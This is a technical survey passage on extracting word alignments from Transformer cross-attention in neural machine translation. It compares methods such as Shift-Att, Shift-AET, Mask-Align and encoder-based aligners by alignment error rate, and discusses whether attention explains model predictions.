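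Pruning heads during further training gives a more detailed picture because the model can adapt as heads are removed. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for every head the model kept, which removed about two thirds of all heads and lowered average BLEU by only 0.28. Both kinds of alignment head remained in the pruned models, so neither is just a by-product that disappears when keeping heads is penalized. However, the procedure removed whichever heads the model could do without, rather than targeting alignment heads.

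The evidence is stronger for the deep heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) pruned English-to-Russian models in the same way and found that the surviving cross-attention heads were mostly in the higher decoder layers. BLEU was only 0.7 points lower with 12 of the 48 cross-attention heads left and even fewer self-attention heads.

Models can translate without learned cross-attention in the shallow layers. When *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* kept a single learned cross-attention head, in the last decoder layer, BLEU recovered from 21.1 to 28.1. Across eight test sets, such models scored 1.1 to 3.3 BLEU points below ordinary Transformers. Spreading extra heads across layers helped more than putting them in the same layer, so attending to the source repeatedly seems useful.

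Xu and colleagues shortened the decoder and lengthened the encoder to compensate. With two decoder layers and ten encoder layers, the English-to-German model translated slightly better than the standard one (28.5 BLEU against 28.0) and 2.3 times as fast. With one decoder layer and eleven encoder layers, it still reached 27.0. A single decoder layer can't first fetch the context of the current word through cross-attention and then use it to choose the next source word, so translation doesn't require these two steps in sequence. A model with six decoder layers may still rely on them, since it was trained with enough layers to do both.

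A model with more accurate alignment heads doesn't necessarily translate better. The fine-tuned models of Zhang and colleagues had higher BLEU scores than the single-direction models in all six directions, but their best current-word head was less accurate in five directions and equally accurate in the sixth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that multilingual training improved the embeddings of rare words, which would help translation without improving the alignment.

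One could test whether an ordinary translation model relies on its current-word heads by switching off only those heads and comparing the damage with that from switching off the same number of other heads in the same layers. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for heads that affect translation in language models. For the encoder-decoder models discussed here, the proposed role of the shallow heads is plausible but has not been tested directly.

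## Choosing the layer without labels, and training an aligner on the result

Choosing the best layer by error rate requires hand-aligned sentences, which most language pairs lack. Chen and colleagues instead trained a second translation model and chose the layers where the two models' alignments agreed most. They then trained a small alignment module on the resulting links, and it had a lower error rate than GIZA++ on all four language pairs they tested.

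### Choosing layers by agreement

If *Schüler* and *student* translate each other, a German-to-English model and an English-to-German model should both link them. The agreement criterion builds on this assumption:

1. Train one Transformer for each translation direction.
2. Set aside some sentence pairs with no marked links. Chen and colleagues used the last 1,000 or so pairs of their training data.
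3. Run both models over these pairs with forced decoding, and extract a separate Shift-Att alignment from every layer of each model.
4. Compare every alignment from one model with every alignment from the other. Two six-layer models give 36 comparisons.
5. Keep the pair of layers that disagree least.

For layer $l$ of one model and layer $m$ of the other, the choice is

$$(l^*, m^*) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{l,\,m}\; \mathrm{AER}\!\left(A^{l}_{x \to y},\, A^{m}_{y \to x}\right)$$

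The second model's links take the place of the human ones. They include no links marked as merely possible, so $S$ and $P$ are the same set $B$, and the formula reduces to

$$1 - \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The result is the same whichever alignment serves as the reference. It measures disagreement between two models, and both could be wrong. For German–English, the disagreement in per cent was:

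| German-to-English model | English-to-German layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 42.2 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 74.4 | 84.8 | 87.1 |
| Layer 2 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 34.6 | 73.0 | 86.7 | 88.2 |
| Layer 3 | 35.7 | 39.1 | **34.2** | 72.3 | 86.1 | 87.6 |
| Layer 4 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 80.6 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| Layer 5 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
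| Layer 6 | 88.8 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.6 |

Disagreement is lowest, at 34.2%, when both models use layer 3. Layer 3 also has the lowest error on the hand-aligned test set in both directions, 20.9% from German to English and 25.7% from English to German. Among the nine pairs of shallow layers, ranking by disagreement gives almost the same order as ranking by average test error.

Even the best layer pair disagrees on about a third of its links, partly because each model gives every word on its output side exactly one link. For *übermorgen* and *the day after tomorrow*, two perfect models would disagree by 60%, because one gives four links and the other gives one. So only the ranking of the layer pairs is informative.

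All the pairs that include layer 5 or 6 disagree by more than 84%, even when both layers are deep. When read at the input step, deep layers wrongly link each word to the source of the next one, so the two models' alignments are off by one word in opposite directions. For *ein Schüler liest* and *a student reads*, the German-to-English model would link *a* to *Schüler* and *student* to *liest*. The English-to-German model would link *ein* to *student* and *Schüler* to *reads*, so the two alignments would have no link in common.

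If this explanation is right, one could also use the criterion to choose the decoding step by adding the alignments with output to the comparison. Chen and colleagues applied the criterion only to alignment with input.

### Limits of the agreement criterion

The criterion needs a model for the reverse direction. Symmetrising the alignments needs one too, so anyone already planning to do that needs no extra model. A multilingual model that translates both ways can supply both alignments. Choosing the layer with the largest vector norm doesn't require a reverse model, but it is unreliable for alignment with output.

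The agreement criterion can also count an error as a success if both models make it. For example, if *wir* and *we* each occur twice in a sentence pair, both models might link the first *wir* to the second *we*.

Results from Garg and colleagues suggest that such coincidences are rare. In their larger model, only about 32% of the links in each direction were correct. After symmetrisation, which starts from the links that both directions share, 94.2% were correct, but the merged alignment contained only 29.6% of the sure links.

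A layer could also score well by linking only a few easy words and leaving the rest unaligned. *Mask-Align* (Chen, Sun and Liu) guards against an extreme version of this. Its training objective rewards agreement between two models, which could agree perfectly by putting all their attention on the empty NULL position, so the objective includes a second term to prevent this.

The evidence for the criterion is narrow. Chen and colleagues print the grid for one language pair and report that layer 3 was also best for the others. All the models used the same six-layer configuration. Any of the three shallow layers would have given a usable alignment in these models, and the best two pairs in the grid differ by only 0.4 points. The criterion clearly separates good layers from bad ones, but it may not reliably pick the best of several good ones. A harder test would be a deep multilingual model or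 Garg and colleagues' larger model, where nobody knows in advance which layers, if any, align well.

### Training a module on the chosen layer

Shift-AET, the second method of Chen and colleagues, adds a small attention module to the chosen layer of an already trained translation model. AET stands for "alignment-enhanced Transformer". At the step where target word $i$ is the input, the module compares the decoder's vector $z_{i+1}$ inside that layer with the encoder's vectors $H$:

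$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(z_{i+1} G^{Q}_{n})\,(H G^{K}_{n})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

This is ordinary cross-attention averaged over $N$ heads, with new matrices $G^Q_n$ and $G^K_n$. The module computes no value vectors because it passes nothing on to the decoder. It outputs only the row of weights $S_i$, and target word $i$ links to the source word with the largest weight.

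The training labels are symmetrised Shift-Att links, which come from the two translation models and involve no human annotation. For a target sentence of $I$ words and a source sentence of $J$ words, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \hat{A}_{i,j}\,\log S_{i,j}$$

Here $\hat{A}_{i,j}$ is 1 if target word $i$ is linked only to source word $j$. If the target word has two links, each gets 0.5. A target word linked to one source word adds 0.22 to the sum if the module gives that source word a weight of 0.8, and 2.30 if the weight is 0.1.

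Training changes only the module and leaves the translation model frozen, so the translations stay exactly the same. The module raises the number of parameters from 36.8 to 37.3 million, or by 1.4%. After symmetrisation, the error rates were:

| Language pair | GIZA++ | Shift-Att | Shift-AET |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 17.8% | 17.9% | 15.4% |
| French–English | 6.1% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Romanian–English | 26.0% | 23.9% | 21.2% |
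| Chinese–English | 18.5% | 20.2% | 17.2% |

Shift-AET beats GIZA++ by 1.3 to 4.8 points. The larger benefit is in a single direction, where the module combines alignment information from two translation models. Shift-AET lowers Shift-Att's error from 17.1% to 9.9% for French to English, and from 20.9% to 15.8% for German to English. GIZA++ is still better in a single direction for French, and slightly better from Chinese to English.

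From German to English, the module's 15.8% error is also lower than the 17.9% error of the links it learned from. The loss function may explain this. A target word with no link in the labels has only zeros in its row of $\hat{A}$, so it adds nothing to the loss. Missing links therefore do little harm, and the module still proposes a link for every word. Symmetrisation tends to produce labels with missing links but few wrong ones.

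The effect is clearer in Garg and colleagues' larger model. Their labels had an error of 54.8%, almost entirely because of missing links. A model trained on those labels had an error of 25.8%, or 19.5% when it could also use the whole target sentence.

### Effect on dictionary-guided translation

Chen and colleagues also tested Shift-AET in dictionary-guided decoding, where it did better than both Naive-Att and Shift-Att:

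| Aligner | BLEU, German to English | BLEU, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Naive-Att | 33.7 | 26.5 |
| Shift-Att | 34.3 | 26.8 |
| Shift-AET | 34.8 | 28.0 |

Shift-AET gains 1.1 and 1.5 BLEU points over Naive-Att, both statistically significant. These gains are modest given how much better the alignments are. From German to English, Shift-AET cuts alignment error from 33.3% to 15.8%, but this improvement raises BLEU less than using the dictionary with the worst aligner does.

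The test overstates the dictionary's benefit. The dictionary's entries come from the human translations of the test sentences, so its words always count toward the BLEU score, whereas a company's list of terms would sometimes contain a different word. This matters less when comparing the aligners, because they all use the same entries.

### Other trained aligners and the words they use

Several other groups trained neural aligners between 2019 and 2021. Their designs differ mainly in which target words the aligner can use when it aligns word $i$.

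The earliest is the extra layer that Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero added to a translation model in 2019. It predicts word $i$ using only a weighted sum of source vectors, so the weights must go to source words that help predict it. An ordinary decoder layer can also use the earlier target words, so its weights don't have to go to those source words.

Word $i$ itself comes in only afterwards. With the rest of the model fixed, gradient descent adjusts the attention weights $A$ for each sentence pair until they make the actual word as probable as possible:

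$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{A}\; p(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x,\, A)$$

Garg and colleagues instead trained one head of the penultimate layer to match symmetrised Naive-Att links, while the whole model continued to learn translation. The decoder runs twice on each training example. The first run hides the later target words, as translation requires, and the second gives the alignment head access to the whole target sentence. Using the whole sentence lowered the AER from 25.4% to 20.2% for German–English, from 30.7% to 26.0% for Romanian–English and from 12.6% to 7.7% for English–French. In the larger model, BLEU stayed within 0.2 points of the ordinary model's.

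In 2020, Zenkel and colleagues extended their gradient search to both directions at once. The search starts from the average of the two models' attention scores, taken before the softmax, and looks for a single table that suits both models. It minimises

$$L = L_F + L_B + \lambda L_C$$

where $L_F$ is low if the table helps the forward model predict the target sentence, and $L_B$ is low if it helps the backward model predict the source sentence. $L_C$ favours tables whose weight gathers in two-by-two squares, because neighbouring words tend to have neighbouring translations.

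For German–English, the joint search gave an AER of 17.9%, against 19.6% for merging the two sets of links with grow-diagonal. Unlike grow-diagonal, which only keeps links that at least one model produced, the joint search can find new ones, such as the correct link between *übereinstimmend* and *proven* in one test sentence.

Running gradient descent on every sentence pair is slow, so Zenkel and colleagues used the resulting links to train an alignment layer that doesn't need this step. This layer uses the whole target sentence and lowered the German–English error further, to 16.3%.

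*Mask-Align* hides target word $i$ and can use all the others. Chen, Sun and Liu show the advantage with a sentence that contains both *Tokyo* and *1968*. A translation model predicting *Tokyo* from only the earlier words might predict *1968* instead, and its attention goes to the wrong source word. Shift-Att also aligns *Tokyo* to the wrong source word in this example, even though it has received *Tokyo* as input. Because *Mask-Align* can also use *1968*, which comes later in the translation, *Tokio* is the only source word left without a counterpart.

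Mask-Align also removes the need to choose a layer, because only its last decoder layer has cross-attention. It trains models for both directions together and penalises differences between their attention tables. Without this penalty and the corresponding method of combining the two tables, the German–English error rises from 14.4% to 17.2%.

After symmetrisation, the trained aligners compare as follows:

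| Aligner | Target words used | Source of labels | German | French | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra layer with search (2019) | earlier words, and word $i$ in the search | none | 21.2% | 10.0% | 27.6% |
| Supervised head (2019) | all | Naive-Att | 20.2% | 7.7% | 26.0% |
| Supervised head (2019) | all | GIZA++ | 16.0% | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| Joint search, then trained layer (2020) | all | joint search | 16.3% | 5.0% | 23.4% |
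| Shift-AET (2020) | earlier words and word $i$ | Shift-Att | 15.4% | 4.7% | 21.2% |
| Mask-Align (2020) | all except word $i$ | none | 14.4% | 4.4% | 19.5% |

Label quality matters about as much as access to the whole sentence. Replacing Naive-Att labels with GIZA++ labels lowered the error of the same supervised head by 2.9 to 4.2 points. Shift-AET, which never uses later target words, does at least as well as the aligners that use all of them, except on French, where its error is 0.1 points higher. Unlike those aligners, it can also align words while a translation is still in progress.

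Mask-Align has the lowest error although it never receives the word it aligns. When all the other words are known, there is little doubt about the hidden one, while a translation model often has several plausible next words. The result therefore need not contradict the idea that alignment with output fails because the target word is missing. Chen, Sun and Liu tuned Mask-Align's settings on 450 hand-aligned Chinese–English sentence pairs, so it is not entirely free of human labels.

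### Aligners based on multilingual encoders

Since about 2020, most new aligners have compared vectors from a multilingual encoder instead of reading attention weights. The encoder processes the two sentences separately and produces a vector for each word or word piece. The aligner computes a table of similarities between every source vector and every target vector, then applies a softmax to each row and, separately, to each column. It links two words if both of their softmax values exceed a threshold. Because both sentences are already complete, this method requires choosing a layer but not a decoding step.

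SimAlign (2020) uses encoders this way without further training. AwesomeAlign (2021) fine-tunes the multilingual BERT encoder on translated text, and AccAlign (2022) uses LaBSE, an encoder trained on pairs of translated sentences. *TransAlign* uses the encoder of the translation model NLLB-200.

*TransAlign* describes alignments from cross-attention as poor, citing earlier studies, but does not test Shift-Att. Its test sets have the same number of sentences as those of Chen and colleagues for four language pairs, so the published figures allow a rough comparison. The three encoder-based aligners appear here without any fine-tuning for alignment:

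| Aligner | German | French | Romanian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift-Att | 17.9% | 6.6% | 23.9% | 20.2% |
| Shift-AET | 15.4% | 4.7% | 21.2% | 17.2% |
| Mask-Align | 14.4% | 4.4% | 19.5% | 13.8% |
| AwesomeAlign | 18.6% | 6.3% | 28.9% | 18.2% |
| AccAlign | 16.4% | 5.2% | 20.8% | 16.2% |
| TransAlign | 17.7% | 6.8% | 20.6% | 18.8% |

Shift-Att is within 0.2 points of TransAlign on German and French, and 1.4 to 3.3 points behind on Chinese and Romanian. Shift-AET beats TransAlign on three of the four pairs, and Mask-Align has the lowest error on all four. Cross-attention is therefore a better source of alignments than *TransAlign* suggests.

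However, the attention-based aligners have an advantage here. Each is trained for a single language pair, and the German–English models were trained on European Parliament proceedings, which are also the source of the test sentences. A single multilingual encoder covers many languages with no new training.

AER also does not fully measure how useful an aligner is. *TransAlign* tested the fine-tuned aligners on label projection, which copies labels such as "person" or "place" from a sentence to its translation. Across two benchmarks covering 28 languages, the average score out of 100 was 78.3 for TransAlign, 76.8 for AccAlign and 73.8 for AwesomeAlign. TransAlign scored highest even though AccAlign had a lower AER on half of the language pairs tested. Labels usually belong to names and other content words, and when *TransAlign* left out function words, its own aligner had the lowest AER on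 six of eight pairs. In an earlier comparison on label projection, *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) got better results with AwesomeAlign than with GIZA++, fast_align or SimAlign.

### The leading aligners in 2026

The most accurate aligners learn from human links. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAlign*, compared their own multilingual aligner with eight others. The main results were:

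| Aligner | German | French | Romanian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIZA++ | 20.6% | 5.9% | 26.4% | 35.1% | 48.0% |
| AwesomeAlign | 13.3% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 13.3% | 37.4% |
| AccAlign | 12.1% | 2.8% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 36.8% |
| WSPAlign, one model per pair | 11.1% | 2.8% | 10.1% | 13.1% | 19.3% |
| OmniAlign | 11.0% | 2.7% | 16.7% | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| BinaryAlign | 7.8% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 4.8% | 14.3% |

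BinaryAlign, published in 2024, leads on all five language pairs. It treats alignment as yes-or-no decisions about whether two words correspond, and trains on hand-aligned sentences. A few hundred of these can be enough to help. OmniAlign's fine-tuning data included 300 sentence pairs for German, 300 for French and 150 for Romanian, though it had 40,700 for Chinese.

The comparison includes no attention-based aligner. Yang and colleagues also used part of the German, French and Romanian test sets for training, which left only 208, 147 and 98 sentence pairs for testing. But on these languages GIZA++ scores within three points of its result in Chen and colleagues' study, so the two studies' figures are roughly comparable. BinaryAlign beats Mask-Align, the best of the attention-based aligners, by 6.6 points for German and 12.1 for Romanian, more than the different test sentences could explain.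 The Chinese figures cannot be compared this way, because the error of GIZA++ is almost twice as high as in Chen and colleagues' study.

BinaryAlign is more accurate than OmniAlign on single Chinese–English sentence pairs but less accurate on longer texts. When Yang and colleagues joined five sentence pairs into one text, BinaryAlign's error rose from 4.8% to 22.8%, while OmniAlign's rose from 8.5% to 8.6%. OmniAlign also had the lower error on five of six language pairs that neither model was trained on.

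General-purpose language models do worse when asked directly for an alignment. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, one example and asked it to list the links. Its error on single sentences was 18.5% for English–French, 43.7% for English–Romanian and 62.8% for English–Japanese. It averaged 36% over six language pairs, compared with 21% for vectors from LaBSE. On whole documents, its error was above 93% for every pair. Wastl and colleagues did not test larger language models, and they cite 2025 work in which language models became competitive after fine-tuning on alignments.

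Statistical aligners remain useful for languages that encoders have not learned. In *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026), the statistical aligner eflomal beat SimAlign on Piedmontese, a regional language of north-western Italy that was missing from the encoder's training data. Statistical aligners and Shift-Att both need only sentences paired with their translations, but Shift-Att needs enough pairs to train a translation model.

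## Whether an accurate alignment explains the model's predictions

An alignment shows which source word a target word translates, but other words may have led the model to predict it. An annotator might link *gentlemen* in *ladies and gentlemen* to the German *Kollegen* ("colleagues"), yet a model that has already produced *ladies and* can predict *gentlemen* with little help from the German. AER compares a model's links with human ones, so it doesn't measure how much each source word influenced the prediction. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) attributes to Wang and colleagues a similar distinction between an alignment model, which identifies words that translate each other, and attention, which serves to predict the next target word.

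The low error of alignment with input therefore does not show how much the alignment explains the model's predictions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that it explains them less than alignment with output does, even though it is more accurate.

### The objection to alignment with input

Alignment with input uses attention weights from a step where the decoder has already received the target word and no longer has to predict it. With forced decoding, this method can link *student* to *Schüler* even if the model would have preferred *pupil*. Ferrando and Costa-jussà describe this as "losing explanation power about the influence of source tokens into the model output".

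They therefore study alignment with output and treat many of its errors as evidence of how the model works. In their part-of-speech figures, prepositions attend mostly to the final tokens far more often than numbers do. A link from *for* to the end token is a bad alignment, but it suggests that the model predicted *for* mostly from the target prefix, the part of the translation that the decoder has already received.

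To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured how much a prediction depends on the source and on the prefix. They added random noise to every source embedding, scaled to 1% of the embedding's length, and ran the model on many noisy copies $\hat{x}^n$ of the sentence. The source contribution is the variance of the target word's probability across the copies:

$$C_S(y_t) = \operatorname{Var}_n\left[P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \hat{x}^{n})\right]$$

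Adding noise to the prefix instead gives the prefix contribution. A second test finds which prefix words matter by using gradients to measure how strongly the probability responds to small changes in each word's embedding.

In their example sentence, the prefix contributes heavily to the prediction of *gentlemen*, with the largest gradient coming from *ladies*. Similarly, *by* depends most on *begin*, and *for* depends strongly on *thanking*. The model predicts *bur*, the first piece of *Burtone*, almost entirely from the source, while the next piece, *t*, also depends on *bur*. The words that depend heavily on the prefix are also the ones that attend to the final tokens.

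This supports the objection, but the paper plots contributions and gradients for just one sentence. The part-of-speech figures cover the whole test set, but they count attention weights and don't measure influence.

Alignment with output can show which source words the model attended to before predicting the next word, but not why it predicted that word rather than another, because the attention weights are the same whichever word comes next.

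### What alignment with input does show

Alignments read at the step where the target word is the decoder's input still show that the model has encoded which words correspond. This is enough to support Chen and colleagues' main claim, that an ordinary Transformer captures alignment implicitly, and to copy HTML tags into a translation.

The objection does apply if "interpretation" means explaining predictions. Chen and colleagues call Shift-Att an interpretation method and compare it with methods that measure influence, but they score all of them by AER. The comparison therefore shows that Shift-Att aligns words more accurately, but not whether it explains the model's predictions better.

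Zhang and colleagues propose that the shallow heads retrieve source context for the next prediction. If so, alignment with the input might also help explain that prediction.

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether attention explains predictions. Ferrando and Costa-jussà cite three studies from 2019 and 2020 that questioned this by changing attention weights without changing the model's output. Other researchers replied that attention can explain predictions under certain conditions. Most of this work concerned self-attention, so it doesn't settle the question for cross-attention.

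### Splitting a prediction between source and prefix

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* measures the two influences as shares of a whole. Its method, layerwise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the predicted word and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer. The total stays constant, so the contributions $R_t$ of the source words $x_i$ and prefix words $y_j$ at step $t$ add up to 1:

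$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

In English-to-French models, the source's share of influence on each prediction falls as the translation gets longer and drops sharply when the model predicts the end marker. Alignment with input uses this step to align the last target word. That alignment may be correct even though the prediction depends unusually little on the source.

The source's share is higher when the prefix comes from the model's own translation than when it comes from a human translation. The model's translations tend to be simpler and to follow the source order more closely. Models trained on more data also rely more on the source. If the prefix comes from an unrelated sentence, the source's share drops at every position, even after a single wrong token.

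Ferrando and colleagues found a similar drop in the source's contribution to hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source. They inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix of a German-to-English model and kept the cases where BLEU fell from at least 20 to at most 3. The source contributed little to these translations. An alignment can't show this directly because it links words without measuring the source's total contribution.

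The two approaches give different results for the source's end token. Its value vector is close to zero, so it passes almost nothing to the decoder, but relevance propagation assigns it more influence on the translation than any other source token. The paper suggests that the model may use it to estimate the distance to the end of the sentence. The end token could also influence other source words inside the encoder, and its information could then reach the decoder through their vectors. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

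### Erasing source words

Two groups concluded in 2019 that attention was inadequate for alignment and measured influence instead. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, removed one source word at a time and measured how far the probability of the target word fell:

$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{(j,0)})$$

$x_{(j,0)}$ is the source sentence with the embedding of word $j$ set to zero. If removing *Schüler* lowers the probability of *student* from 0.9 to 0.1, the score for *Schüler* is 0.8. The target word is linked to the source word with the highest score.

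Li and colleagues also tried replacing the source word with randomly sampled words. With 50 samples per word, the Chinese-to-English AER was 41.7%, compared with 41.8% for the zero embedding, which needs only one run per word.

Attention was rejected because of its high error. In a six-layer German-to-English model, attention from the best layer had an alignment error rate (AER) of 54.0%, slightly worse than a simple measure of which words tend to occur together in the training data (53.0%). Using erasure instead of attention lowered the error to 42.8%, still far above the 26.6% of the word aligner fast_align.

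Li and colleagues' results by layer are puzzling. Layer 5 had an error of 82.4%, although other studies of six-layer models found that layer best for alignment with output. Layers 3 and 4 had the lowest errors, which looks more like alignment with input. The formulas in their paper also use word $i$ as the decoder's input at step $i$, so they may have read the weights one step later than they intended. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe all earlier work as alignment with output.

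### Following the gradient

Ding and colleagues wanted a score that, unlike an attention weight, changes with the word being predicted. They asked which source word "contributed" most to that word. Their answer uses the gradient of the target word's probability with respect to a source word's embedding $W_{s_i}$:

$$\psi(s_i, t_j) = \frac{\partial p(t_j \mid x)}{\partial W_{s_i}} \cdot W_{s_i}$$

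The score can be negative, unlike earlier gradient scores based on absolute values. In one test sentence, the German *nur* ("only") strongly lowers the probability of *should*. Taking the absolute value would make *nur* look like a good match for *should*, but the signed score rules it out.

Plain gradients give poor word alignments in a Transformer, with a German-to-English AER of 77.7%. They describe the model's behavior only very close to the actual input, and its output can change abruptly nearby. Ding and colleagues therefore used SmoothGrad, averaging the gradients over 30 noisy copies of the input. This lowered the AER to 36.4%, compared with 53.4% for attention in the final layer.

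Chen and colleagues compared both methods with attention from better-chosen layers. These are the symmetrised error rates and the computation per sentence pair:

| Method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 34.4% | 23.1% | 35.6% | one forward pass per source word, plus one |
| Smoothed gradients | 29.0% | 15.3% | 32.7% | 30 forward and backward passes |
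| Naive-Att | 28.1% | 16.0% | 30.9% | one forward pass |
| Shift-Att | 17.9% | 6.6% | 23.9% | one forward pass |

Even Naive-Att has a lower error than erasure on all three pairs and a lower error than gradients on two. Much of the influence methods' apparent advantage in 2019 therefore came from comparing them with attention read from a poor layer or, perhaps, the wrong step.

### What a high error means for an influence method

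A method that correctly measures influence should sometimes disagree with human links. In Li and colleagues' example, *Zheng He is a world famous navigator*, the Chinese source has no word for *a*. Erasure still has to link *a* to some source word, and it links it to the word for *navigator*. When they also applied erasure to the target prefix, *is* had the strongest influence on *a*. AER counts the link to *navigator* as an error, although that may be the most influential source word.

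Li and colleagues tested how common this is by dividing target words according to whether the most influential word was in the source or in the prefix. About 70% depended more on the source. The German-to-English error rates were:

| Method | All words | Mostly from the source | Mostly from the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 42.8% | 33.9% | 65.2% |
| fast_align | 27.1% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

Erasure does much worse on words that come mostly from the prefix, as expected if it measures influence. But fast_align, which uses no information about how the model predicts words, also does worse on them, so some of these words must simply be harder to align. Erasure is also 11.3 points worse than fast_align on words that come mostly from the source, so reliance on the prefix doesn't explain the whole gap.

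Forced decoding, in which the model is made to produce an existing translation, may explain more of the alignment error. If the model would have predicted *pupil* where the translation has *student*, measuring what made it predict *student* makes little sense. Li and colleagues annotated 200 of the model's own Chinese-to-English translations by hand. On these, erasure had a lower error than fast_align (20.4% against 25.2%), whereas on existing translations its error was higher (41.8% against 36.6%). Ding and colleagues' gradient method also aligned the model's own German-to-English translations better than existing ones, with an error of 26.6% instead of 36.4%, although an automatic aligner supplied the reference links.

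The German-to-English model's first choice differed from the human translation more often when the erasure link for the target word was wrong (35.6% of the time) than when it was correct (23.6%). Li and colleagues conclude that alignment errors are likely to cause translation errors, but a difficult or unusually free translation could also cause both.

A high AER can therefore mean that an influence method is wrong, that the model relied on different words than a human would expect, or that the correct links are debatable. Ding and colleagues could not separate these causes. They advise against using word alignment to judge gradient methods and recommend tasks with a clear answer, such as subject-verb agreement. In *the keys to the cabinet are*, for example, the plural *are* should depend on *keys*.

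### Context mixing in the encoder

Even at the right decoding step, a large attention weight on a source position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there strongly influenced the prediction. The decoder attends to the encoder's output vectors, each of which also contains information from the rest of the sentence, an effect researchers call context mixing.

Ferrando and colleagues traced the mixing with a method called ALTI+. For each encoder layer, they built a table $C^l$ of how much every input vector contributes to every output vector. Multiplying the tables of all $L$ layers adds up every route from a source word to an encoder output:

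$$C^{\text{enc}} = C^{L} \cdot C^{L-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

In a six-layer German-to-English model, the word at a given position contributed on average 41% of the encoder's output at that position. In the 12-layer multilingual model M2M, it contributed 47%. On average, more than half of the output therefore came from other words. The word's own contribution was still far above the roughly 10% that Brunner and colleagues found in BERT with another method.

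An invented example shows how mixing can change the explanation. Suppose a model is about to predict *reads* for *ein Schüler liest*, and the cross-attention contributions of the three encoder positions are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5:

| Encoder position | Contribution to the decoder | From *ein* | From *Schüler* | From *liest* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ein* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *Schüler* | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
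| *liest* | **0.5** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total contribution of the word | | 0.19 | **0.43** | 0.38 |

The position of *liest* contributes the most, which gives the correct alignment. But the word *Schüler* contributes more in total, because its information also reaches the decoder through the other two positions. This could make sense, since a singular subject takes *reads* rather than *read*.

The encoder's mixing of information across positions harms alignment less than it harms explanation. An aligner only has to find the source position that corresponds to the target word, and the low error rates of Shift-Att show that positions usually still correspond to their words. But explaining a prediction requires tracing the information back through the encoder.

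ALTI+ does this and also follows the prefix, but it stops at the decoder's last layer, before the model turns that layer's vector into word probabilities. It therefore gives the same result for every possible next word, just as alignment with output does. Erasure and gradients don't have this problem because they use the probability of a particular word.

### Comparing cross-attention with influence in speech models

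*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) directly compared attention weights with measured influence in three encoder-decoder models. The smallest has 125 million parameters and transcribes English. The other two, with 474 and 878 million, transcribe and translate English and Italian. The attention weights for each word came from the step that predicts it.

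They masked random parts of the audio 20,000 times and recorded how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. This gives a saliency map of how much each part of the audio affects each output word. They made a second map by masking the encoder's output vectors instead. Comparing attention with both maps shows how much of any mismatch comes from context mixing in the encoder.

The table gives the correlation between attention and each map, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. The heads within each layer are averaged:

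| Model and task | Audio, best layer | Audio, all layers averaged | Encoder output, best layer | Encoder output, all layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, English transcription | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.745 | 0.752 |
| Largest, English transcription | 0.611 | 0.621 | 0.699 | 0.718 |
| Largest, Italian transcription | 0.518 | 0.544 | 0.619 | 0.573 |
| Largest, English to Italian | 0.529 | 0.551 | 0.668 | 0.683 |
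| Largest, Italian to English | 0.467 | 0.492 | 0.553 | 0.633 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of the relevance of the input and, at best, 52% to 75% of the relevance of the encoder output. These percentages are the correlations of the layer averages multiplied by 100, so they don't measure the share of influence that attention captures. By the more usual measure, the squared correlation, attention accounts for roughly 24% to 40% of the variation in the audio maps and 27% to 57% in the encoder-output maps.

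When all layers are averaged, the correlations with the encoder output are 0.03 to 0.18 higher than those with the audio. Context mixing therefore explains part of the mismatch, but a substantial gap remains even for the vectors that cross-attention reads directly.

In a second test, which doesn't depend on correlations, Papi and colleagues removed the audio that each method ranked as most important, 5% at a time, and measured how quickly the smallest model's transcription got worse. A higher score means the method was better at finding the audio the model needed. Attention scored 41.2 and the full saliency map 91.3. Much of this difference arises because attention only picks out moments in time, while the full map also picks out sound frequencies. A saliency map reduced to moments in time scored 52.9, so attention scored about four fifths as high as a map with the same level of detail.

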